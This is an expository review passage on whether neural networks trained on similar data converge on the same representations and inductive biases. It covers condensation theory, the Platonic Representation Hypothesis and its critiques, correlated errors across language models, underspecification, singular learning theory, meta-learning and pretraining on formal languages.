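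A condensation is perfect if answering any set of questions takes exactly as much information as the answers contain. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that this requires any one observation to determine every latent that contributes to it, and the latents to satisfy certain independence conditions. Eisenstat proves that two learners with perfect condensations of the same data agree about the latents shared by any set of observations. If each learner collects the latents that contribute to every observation in the set, whether or not they also contribute to others, each collection determines the other. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which one latent contributes to every observation.

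Eisenstat also has a version for imperfect condensations, but how widely it applies is unclear. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) gives an example with dice, calls it somewhat artificial, and asks for better ones. Some natural data, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene, may not meet the strongest conditions. For a random walk, in which a quantity moves up or down by chance at each step, two reasonable systems of latents don't match one to one, but a few latents in one together nearly determine each latent in the other. That might still be enough to translate a value, though less neatly.

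Demski's more basic objections are that even approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. These objections are serious if the theory is meant to predict which concepts real minds will form. A mind with limited time and memory has reason to keep the distinctions that matter for its own goals, so two learners with different values might well organise the same data differently. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the broader hypothesis that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same concepts.

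*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives a related result for language models. It assumes that hidden concepts generate text and that the data meet a technical diversity condition. Under these assumptions, the internal representations of a model that predicts the next word are approximately a linear transformation of the log probabilities of those concepts, given the text so far. A model could then represent a concept in a form that is fairly easy to find, whether or not it had any goal defined in terms of that concept.

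Kirchner computed condensation scores for features extracted from small language models and found that the best extraction method depended on the kind of concept in the data. Kirchner did not test whether two good condensations of the same data agree, but suggests a fairly simple test, which is to train two feature-extracting networks from different random starting points and compare the concepts they find.

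## Do different neural networks trained on the same data become alike?

James Betker, then at OpenAI, argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. Betker had trained many generative models and noticed that, given the same data, almost every model with enough weights and training time "converges to the same point". Large image generators built on quite different principles produced the same images. Betker concluded that architecture and training settings affect only how efficiently a model reaches that point.

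The post describes Betker's impression from many training runs and contains no measurements. Theory supports part of his claim. Average log loss is lowest when a network predicts the true probabilities, so flexible networks with plenty of data should come to agree about inputs like those in the data. But his conclusion also covers inputs barely represented in the data, where the theory doesn't guarantee agreement.

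### Training paths on one set of images

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. This dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The configurations differed in architecture, size, training algorithm, settings and random initial weights. Some networks were convolutional, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. Others were fully connected, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Another architecture was a vision transformer, which learns which parts of an image to combine. Saving each network about 70 times during training produced 151,407 snapshots.

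Mao and colleagues described each snapshot by the probabilities it gave to the ten classes for every training image, which takes 450,000 independent numbers. They measured how far apart two snapshots p and q were by averaging this quantity over the images:

−ln Σ √( p(c) × q(c) )

where the sum runs over the classes c. It is zero if the probabilities are identical. Just three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in these distances, and 50 captured 98%. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the same paths as the others.

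Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since most networks start near equal probabilities for all classes and end near the correct labels. But they could have taken very different routes between those points, and they took similar ones. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, a 2025 follow-up, argues that the low dimension comes from the task, not from the networks being inflexible. That supports Betker's view that the data mostly determine what a network learns.

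However, the paths differed mainly by architecture, then by training algorithm, and initial weights mattered little. The differences between architectures were larger on the test images than on the training images. Among networks with at most 10% training error, the final distance from the correct labels was at most 0.02 on training images (a typical probability of 0.96 for the correct label) and reached 0.58 on test images (a typical probability of 0.31). The median test error was 9.6% for large residual networks, a convolutional type, and 39.7% for fully connected ones, although both had almost no training error. Networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes.

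These networks fitted the same data almost perfectly, yet they disagreed about new images from the same source. They had 50,000 training images, but Mao and colleagues also found a difference on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes. A residual network and a vision transformer both had median training errors of about 16% on it, but the residual network's test error was 25% and the transformer's was 42%. Far more data might still close that gap, since a preference for nearby pixels is a soft bias. But the amount needed can evidently be large, and it depends on the architecture.

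### Language models that make the same mistakes

Good language models often agree because they are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 60% of these questions, compared with the 33% expected if each model chose at random among the three wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

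On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Random guessing is a weak baseline. Many test questions include a tempting wrong answer that would attract even unrelated learners, including people. The questions that the best models still miss may have the most tempting wrong answers, or mistakes in the answer key. Either could produce the link between accuracy and shared errors without any deeper convergence.

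Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so correctness can't explain why models answer them alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river.

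Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. The river metaphor also still appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models.

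Neither paper asked people for metaphors, so we can't tell how many would also have chosen a river. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared language models with people on creative tasks. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were.

The bigger problem for Betker's claim is that nobody controlled the training data in these comparisons. Companies train on overlapping text, some of it generated by other companies' models, and Jiang and colleagues suggest both as possible causes of the similarity. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but agreement that close suggests a common origin.

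Copying is a particular problem because a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's inductive bias through the data. The two models might then agree even if their architectures would have led them to disagree after training on the same human text.

### How to compare the insides of two networks

A network's representation of an input is the list of values that the units in one of its layers take when it processes that input. We can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the fifth unit in one doesn't correspond to the fifth unit in the other. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network represents as similar. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), two language models would probably both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "jellyfish", but might differ on whether "dog" is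 closer to "cat" or to "wolf".

One common measure is neighbour overlap. For each input, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculate what share of them the two lists have in common. The average over all inputs is the score. Another measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, uses all the similarities at once. If K_A and K_B are the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs, adjusted so that their rows and columns average zero, then

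CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / ( ‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖ )

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 when the tables match up to a scaling factor.

Both measures can compare a vision model with a language model using captioned pictures. The vision model processes the pictures and the language model processes the captions, so the two tables refer to the same items.

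### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their data and training objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should learn to represent the same underlying reality.

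"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. It then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better language models had higher neighbour overlap with the vision models, meaning that the captions they represented as most similar more often belonged to the pictures that the vision models represented as most similar.

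Huh and colleagues offer several reasons to expect different networks to become alike. Every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that can handle them all. Larger networks can also represent more functions, so two large networks are more likely than two small ones to be able to represent the best solution. Both arguments resemble the theory of merging, because additional tasks provide data that separate hypotheses and greater size removes restriction biases.

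Convergence between models trained on different data is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than convergence between models trained on the same dataset. Quanta Magazine explains that models that share a dataset may just be learning its quirks. Learning the same quirks would still support Betker's claim.

The scores are modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with one vision model and one language model in *Back into Plato's Cave*, and found a neighbour overlap of 0.135 for k = 10, where chance would give about 0.01. On average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

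Koepke and colleagues then searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the overlap fell to 0.008. With few items, both models may match a picture of a car with the only other car, but with millions, the vision model may find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make. The overlap stayed stable in the larger search for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data. It also stayed stable for image–text pairs when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the number of items. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer structure within them.

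### Does the similarity come from the measure?

CKA can also give unrelated representations high scores. If two networks each independently assign 1,000 random numbers to each of 1,000 inputs, their CKA will be about 0.5. With 8,000 numbers per input, it will be about 0.89. Larger networks have wider layers, so their scores can rise without any convergence. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score across all pairs of layers from the two networks. Comparing more pairs raises the highest score expected by chance.

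In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for both effects. They repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures, reran the whole analysis each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart inputs are. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the university where they did much of the work, Gröger says that the remaining differences matter for alignment.

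The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over many layers can destroy a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from each model's individual properties. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They also attribute at least part of the collapse in Koepke and colleagues' larger search to the number of items compared, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances when there are more items. Whether models converge in overall structure therefore remains an open question, but the evidence that they share rough neighbourhoods is fairly solid.

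Two networks that represent the same inputs as similar may still differ in which concepts they separate, such as the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. Networks can also behave alike without having similar representations, as Koepke and colleagues note, so representations and behaviour need separate tests.

### Architecture, objective or amount of data?

*The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) finds that architecture is the main predictor of vision models' representations, which suggests that training data doesn't fully determine them. Transformers resemble other transformers, convolutional networks resemble one another somewhat less closely, and similarity between the two groups is low. The same grouping appears on images unlike those in training. But some of these models share more than their architecture. For instance, the transformers include both CLIP and LLaVA, and LLaVA takes its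 image encoder from CLIP.

*MOSAIC* (2026) compares models that analyse microscope images of tissue and finds that a shared training objective predicts similarity more consistently than a shared architecture. Sharing an objective had a positive effect on similarity in all six groups of images and on all seven measures. Sharing an architecture was even associated with slightly lower CKA similarity at one magnification.

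The evidence on language models is more limited. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models that read text only from left to right with a fourth whose encoder reads in both directions. In the middle layers, CKA was between 0.16 and 0.42 among the first three models and at most 0.11 between them and the fourth. A second measure was inconclusive, and the fourth model also had a different training objective.

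That study found that untrained networks had higher CKA scores than trained ones, perhaps because random representations tend to score high. But *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that, on two other comparisons, trained image encoders were 30 to 100 times as aligned as copies with random weights. Most of the similarity between those trained encoders must come from learning, although architecture can still affect what the networks learn.

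Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, two learners with different training objectives come to agree on which pairs of inputs are closer together than others, but not on the distances. This may help explain why objectives matter, but the explanation is only partial, because several of the paper's predictions failed for real networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

The amount of data has a clearer effect. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, divide a representation into a signal that all models share, a bias specific to the model, and noise from limited data. They found that language models and text-embedding models were more alike on common words than on rare ones. The noise appeared to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times as much noise.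 Subtracting each model's average representation, which removes some of its bias, consistently made models more alike.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations*, found another predictor of similarity between vision models, roughly the number of independent ways a model's representations of similar images vary. Models with a lower number were more alike and classified new images better. Larger size and more training data both reduced the number. These are correlations, but like the result on word frequency, they fit the idea that networks agree most where they have the most data.

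### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

In a well-known 2019 experiment, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same architecture, pretrained weights and examples. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer differed.

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence contains the same words but doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. In the training data, a sentence made of words from the first usually did follow from it, so a rule based on shared words and a rule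 based on grammar gave mostly the same answers. Chance differences between training runs affected which rule a network relied on.

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, named this problem underspecification and found it in many applications. For example, they trained networks to detect eye disease, again varying only the random choices made in training. These networks could score almost equally on standard tests but differ much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

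Initial weights made little difference in Mao and colleagues' experiment, where the test images came from the same source as the training images. The BERT runs also agreed on tests drawn from the same source as their training data. Two networks can therefore look identical on tests that resemble their training data.

BERT is tiny by current standards, so its scores are a poor guide to how often today's models would confuse the doctor with the lawyer. But the confusion arises because the data barely separate two rules, and that problem can affect a network of any size.

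### Does more training make inductive bias irrelevant?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) that inductive bias will not become negligible as networks and datasets grow. A Bayesian learner's prior does matter less and less as data accumulate, but only when the hypotheses are fixed and make different predictions.

The argument starts from double descent. As networks trained on the same data get larger, their error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where a network can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. All the networks past the peak fit the training data perfectly, so a closer fit can't explain why the larger ones do better. Training must be selecting better solutions from among the many that fit. Hubinger infers that inductive bias accounts for all the improvement past the peak, and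 that the bias is roughly towards simplicity. A larger network would then learn a simpler solution, despite having more weights.

In the comments, a reader, samsamoa, points out that double descent appears only when training continues for far longer than necessary. Developers often stop training when the error on held-out data stops improving, and this error then keeps falling as networks get larger, with no peak. Hubinger accepts this but replies that double descent still helps explain why larger models are better. samsamoa thinks fit and bias both improve gradually across all model sizes.

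Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that double descent occurs in most realistic settings. Shah also says that bias matters more when the network grows and the data stay fixed, because there are more possibilities to choose from with the same data, and less when only the data grow. Shah expects powerful AI systems to have too few weights to fit all their data, in which case Hubinger's argument wouldn't apply to them directly.

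Another commenter, John Maxwell, objects to the word "simple". A function can be smooth but need a long description, or have a short description but make sudden jumps, so training could favour smooth functions without favouring short programs.

Shah's objection is strongest for language models, which don't fit their training text perfectly. But it concerns how well a network predicts data like its training data. The BERT runs didn't fit their training data perfectly either, yet they differed widely on the swapped sentences. So Hubinger's conclusion can hold for unfamiliar situations even if double descent is rare in practice.

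### When do data outweigh bias?

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this comparison more exact. It applies Bayes' rule to models such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights can compute the same function. A solution is then a whole region of weight settings instead of a single hypothesis. After n examples, the region's posterior probability is roughly proportional to e^(−C), where

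C = n × L + λ × ln n

Here L is the solution's average log loss per example. λ measures the solution's complexity by how quickly the region shrinks as we require a loss closer to the solution's best, so a solution that needs precise weights has a high λ. In ordinary statistical models λ is half the number of adjustable parameters, but in neural networks it can be far smaller.

The first term grows in proportion to n, while the second grows only with log n. As n increases, a solution that predicts the data even slightly better than another is eventually favored, though the simpler one can be favored until then.

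Suppose a learner starts out thinking it equally likely that a coin's heads rate is exactly 0.7 (λ = 0) and that it is some unknown rate between 0 and 1 (λ = ½). If 71% of tosses land heads, the first option is wrong, but it is still 22 times as probable as the second after 1,000 tosses and 8 times as probable after 10,000. The two are equally probable after about 20,000 tosses. After 100,000, the second is about 90 million times as probable as the first.

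Suppose a network has two possible solutions whose λ differs by 10, and they give the same predictions except on a small share of examples, where the simpler one loses 1 nat more. If they differ on 2% of examples, as in the training levels with a randomly placed coin, the more complex solution catches up after about 4,200 examples. If they differ on one example in a million, it catches up only after about 190 million. The number of examples on which they differ is similar, about 83 in the first case and 190 in the second. Repeating data on which the two solutions agree contributes almost nothing, and a curriculum that includes a few hundred well-chosen examples can replace a vast one without them.

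If the solutions always agree on the training data, their losses are equal and only the second term is left. For two fixed hypotheses, such as the two goals in CoinRun, Bayes' rule would leave the odds unchanged. But here the odds for the simpler solution grow in proportion to n^10, so going from 10,000 examples to a million multiplies them by 10^20.

The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which ordinary training only approximates. But if the formula holds even roughly for ordinary training, more data of the same kind can strengthen a bias. If different solutions are simple for two architectures, their predictions would then differ more in unfamiliar situations, even as they became indistinguishable on the training data.

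## Can training data supply the bias that an architecture lacks?

More data of the same kind may not make two architectures agree in unfamiliar situations, but training on another kind of data first might give them the same bias. This works for the coin learners. Learner A starts with a Beta(1,1) prior, which treats every heads rate as equally probable, while learner B starts with a Beta(1,99) prior, which makes it nearly sure that the rate is close to zero. If A sees 98 tails in a row, its prior also becomes Beta(1,99), and the two will make identical forecasts if they see the same tosses from then on.

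Earlier data can serve the same function as a built-in assumption, because each posterior becomes the prior for the data that follow. Data can create a soft bias or gradually remove one, but they can't restore a hypothesis that the learner rules out. Learner C, for example, gives no weight to rates above one half, so no run of tosses will give it the same beliefs as learner A.

### Does the order of the lessons matter?

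Suppose a Bayesian learner sees two batches of evidence, E₁ and E₂, which are independent once a hypothesis H is given. Then

P(H | E₁, E₂) ∝ P(E₂ | H) × P(E₁ | H) × P(H)

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the learner ends in the same state whichever batch comes first. If A sees 98 tails and then a thousand tosses with 700 heads, it gives the next toss a 0.64 chance of heads, and it does the same if the 98 tails come last. A curriculum can therefore affect such a learner only through the data it contains, not their order.

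This requires a fixed list of hypotheses, because a learner that invents new ones when its predictions fail might invent different ones if the data came in a different order. The hypotheses must also treat the order as irrelevant. If a coin might change after the millionth toss, for example, rearranging the tosses changes the evidence.

Gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts weights to reduce the current error, has no such guarantee. For example, a learner using gradient descent on squared error could store one estimate of the heads rate, starting at 0.5, and move it a fifth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. The table shows the probability of heads that each learner gives after two heads and two tails in different orders.

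| Tosses seen | A, order HHTT | A, order TTHH | Gradient learner, HHTT | Gradient learner, TTHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Recent tosses affect the gradient learner more than earlier ones. Shrinking its steps at the right rate would turn it into A. In a network, however, the effect of changing one weight depends on the other weights, and smaller steps don't generally remove the effect of order.

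Early lessons can also have a lasting influence. In the game CoinRun, the coin normally sits at the end wall. Suppose a network predicts reward by adding w₁ if it sees the coin and w₂ if it sees the wall. In the training levels it always sees both, and the reward is 1. If both weights start at 0, they rise together and stop at ½ each. If earlier lessons with a coin and no wall have already raised w₁ to 1, the error is zero from the start and w₂ stays at 0. Both networks fit the training levels perfectly, and further training on those levels changes neither, but for a coin without a wall the first predicts a reward of ½ and the second predicts 1.

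If the coin-only lessons come last, the weights end at 1 and ½, so the network still assigns value to a bare wall. Repeated passes over both kinds of lesson would correct the error that remains after a single pass.

### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, ask how much such effects shape real networks. They define path dependence as how sensitive a network's behaviour is to the details of its training. When it is extremely strong, the circuits that a network forms early (groups of weights that carry out part of the task) survive to the end, and which circuits form varies from run to run. When it is extremely weak, better circuits replace the early ones and nearly all runs reach the same solution. Priors and updates describe training fairly well in the weak case, but in the strong case we would have to trace what the network learns at each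 stage.

Strong path dependence would help developers, because a check halfway through training would reveal much about the finished network and a small early intervention could have a large effect. But two laboratories that followed almost the same recipe could get quite different results. Hebbar and Hubinger don't claim to know whether strong or weak path dependence is closer to the truth.

The evidence on path dependence is mixed. The BERT runs scored very differently on sentences with swapped words because of chance differences, including the order of examples. But image classifiers that had first learned random labels soon rejoined the usual training path. One reader of the post pointed to "induction heads", circuits that continue repeated patterns, which appear at about the same point in training across many model sizes. But another cited "ossification", in which earlier training leaves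 a network less able to learn from later data. A third suggested that path dependence varies between training processes, which seems most plausible.

Training could be sensitive to early intervention even when results vary little between runs, although Hebbar and Hubinger guess that sensitivity and variation tend to go together. For example, almost every random start could lead to one solution while a brief, deliberate change to early training reliably leads to another. Similar results across ordinary runs are therefore weak evidence that a curriculum can't change the outcome.

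### Learning a starting point

Meta-learning searches deliberately for initial weights that make later learning easy. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a task at random from a large family of related tasks.
2. Copy the network and train the copy briefly on a few examples of the task.
3. Test the copy on other examples of the same task.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a fresh copy, trained in the same way, would have done better on the test.

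After thousands of rounds, the original network may not perform any of the tasks well, but it can learn each of them quickly. In symbols, if θ is the list of initial weights, the copy's weights after one training step are

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ)

where ∇L_train(θ) is the gradient of the loss on the task's training examples. Meta-learning chooses θ to minimise the average test loss of θ′ over the family of tasks. In the version called Meta-SGD it also chooses α, which holds a separate step size for every weight (⊙ means that each weight's gradient is multiplied by its own step size).

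The Bayesian counterpart is a learner that has tossed thousands of coins from one mint. If the coins' heads rates follow a Beta(50,50) distribution, the learner can use that distribution as its prior for the next coin. Seven heads in ten tosses would move its forecast only to 0.52, while A would move to 0.67. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the learned initial weights as a prior in this sense.

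### Four architectures, three families of tasks

Bencomo and colleagues used Meta-SGD to test whether very different architectures could acquire the same bias. They meta-trained 430 models of four kinds: fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), convolutional networks (CNNs), transformers, and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. After meta-training, each network had one step to learn a new task. Comparison networks with the same architectures started from random weights and took up to 200 steps.

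In the first family of tasks, the networks saw objects with four features, such as colour and size, and had to learn a rule for which objects belonged to a category. The objects came as pictures or as strings of four bits. With ten labelled examples, the randomly started networks reached 77.5% to 85.9% accuracy after 200 steps, depending on architecture and input format, while the meta-trained networks reached 93.5% to 94.7% after one step. Differences in accuracy between architectures almost disappeared, but the networks could still have made different mistakes.

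In the second family, a network saw noisy remainders from dividing some of the numbers below 100 by an unknown number m, and had to predict the remainders for the others. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained networks on odd values of m and tested them on even ones. With 20 samples, the average squared error was between 0.9 and 2.5. For networks that started from random weights, it was between 5.3 and 35.4 after ten steps.

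When Bencomo and colleagues instead meta-trained on values of m up to 20 and tested on 21 to 40, every architecture failed. Even when the samples included every number from 0 to 99, leaving noise as the only source of uncertainty, the meta-trained networks did worse after one learning step than networks that started from random weights. An LSTM reading bit strings had an average error of 112.8, compared with 37.6 from a random start. In the plotted examples, a meta-trained LSTM produced curves like those from its earlier tasks, despite clear evidence for a different one. Meta-training had given these networks a strong prior that was wrong for the new tasks, and one step of learning could not overcome it.

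In the third family, the networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-trained on 30 alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

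Meta-training brought the transformer from far behind the CNN to nearly level with it, and past a CNN that had no meta-training. But when meta-training used only twelve ancient alphabets, the transformer lost 34 points and the CNN lost 5. Five European alphabets were enough to restore the transformer to 89.6%, so the choice of alphabets mattered more than the number. The CNN's built-in assumptions about images made up for much of what the ancient alphabets lacked. The LSTM performed poorly even with all 30 alphabets.

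Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a network must go well beyond its meta-training. That is a fair summary of how small networks behave on small problems. But the result may not be due to the initial weights alone, since Meta-SGD also tuned the step sizes.

A network can also take a bias from another network. MIT EECS's *Guided learning lets “untrainable” neural networks realize their potential* describes a method that briefly trains one network to match the internal representations of another, the guide. With this training, networks that researchers had dismissed as ineffective became usable. The guide could even be untrained, in which case it could pass on only the bias of its architecture.

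### Can a network learn a chosen prior?

Meta-learning gives a network whatever bias helps with its practice tasks. McCoy and Griffiths, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to choose the bias in advance. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They defined a prior that favours languages with short descriptions, drew 25,000 languages from it, and meta-trained an LSTM on them.

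They then tested it on 56 languages it had not seen. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner designed for such languages, while the meta-trained LSTM came close to the Bayesian learner. The meta-trained LSTM was also much faster, taking at most 2.5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week. Training the network on all 25,000 languages at once, without the copying and testing, worked substantially worse.

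The bias helped less with English. Both kinds of LSTM trained on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. McCoy and Griffiths measured a perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per word) of 19.67 for the meta-trained network and 19.75 for the ordinary one, a difference in log loss of only 0.004 nats per word. With a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, the perplexities were 51.2 and 57.4, a difference of 0.11 nats per word. The benefit should shrink like this if a bias matters most when data are scarce. The meta-trained network also handled deeply nested phrases better in most tests, even after training on all the text. Still, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* disputes that these simulations show rapid learning of English, and the small gain on the full text somewhat supports that doubt.

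Researchers also dispute what the network had learned. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 languages, sampling simple languages more often for some networks and complex ones more often for others. The two groups did equally well on new languages, though the first should have done better if the networks had learned a preference for simplicity.

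Networks meta-trained on a single language could do better still if that language required something like counting, such as one whose strings contain equal numbers of As, Bs and Cs, in that order. A prior copied from one language should be useless for any other, so Goodale and colleagues infer that meta-training builds reusable mechanisms, such as counters. They didn't look for counters inside the networks, but they repeated the experiment with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler relatives of LSTMs and which earlier work had found unable to count. Like learner C, the GRUs gave no weight to the solution that the data favoured, and they gained nothing from the same meta-training.

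In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well and colleagues (2026) object that McCoy and Griffiths found a good starting point rather than a prior. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the loss on new strings rose, most clearly for languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training. The network's bias faded with more training steps on the same data, whereas a Bayesian learner's prior doesn't weaken when the learner sees the same data again.

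They also argue that the original score was too lenient because it counted only the 25 most common strings. After 1,000 examples of strings with n As followed by n Bs, the meta-trained network had a perfect score. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38, while the Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works for any n. The longest string in the 1,000 examples had n = 16, so the network did generalise to some extent, but even with 100,000 examples it reached only n = 45. An LSTM can represent the exact rule, so the failure probably isn't due to its architecture. The network had acquired a useful bias, but one much weaker than the prior McCoy and Griffiths intended.

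### Brackets before English

A simpler approach is to train a language model on an artificial language and then on ordinary text. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) did this in *Injecting structural hints* with models the size of GPT-2. They trained each model on a single kind of formal structure, then on English, Japanese or Basque.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four artificial languages for training transformers before English. The most effective language had 64 kinds of bracket, and every bracket had to close, but pairs could cross, as in ( [ ) ]. A model with a billion weights that trained on this language first reached the same loss on English as one trained only on English, using 33% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. The English-only model used about 1.6 billion tokens.

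Their smaller experiments, with models of 160 million weights, help to explain the gain. About 30 million tokens of crossing brackets gave the best result, and much longer training on them made the model worse at English. Random strings also did harm, so the benefit depended on the kind of data. The brackets helped more than the same amount of extra English. All four artificial languages improved the models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while extra English at the start did not.

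Hu and colleagues propose that a good preparatory language must have nested structure, as human language does, and that transformers must be able to learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. A language in which each string is a repeated sequence, such as 123123, didn't meet the second condition and didn't reduce the loss on English at all. The second condition means that the best early curriculum depends on the architecture. They also report that if a model had come to rely on certain attention heads for brackets, those heads, which determine which earlier words the model uses, remained important for grammar. This fits Goodale and colleagues' view that mechanisms transfer.

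### Does a sense of grammar come from architecture or data?

To turn "The dogs that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. The rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, which requires knowing how the phrases nest. A simpler rule, to move the first auxiliary, would incorrectly give "Can the dogs that swim will bark?" Both rules turn "The dogs will bark" into "Will the dogs bark?" Researchers can therefore train a network only on sentences where the rules agree, then test it on sentences where they differ to see which rule it learned.

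*How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) reviews earlier experiments of this kind. LSTMs and transformers that learned the task from scratch did not follow the nested rule. T5 and BART, two transformers first trained on large amounts of text, did follow it after learning the same task. Because the task's examples were consistent with both rules, this is strong evidence that data can supply a bias that an architecture lacks.

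Their own experiments varied both the pretraining text and the shape of the transformer. Speech addressed to children instilled the bias toward nested structure with about a tenth as much text as Wikipedia or web pages. Adding layers helped more than widening them. The amount of data needed to instill the bias therefore depended on both the kind of text and the network.

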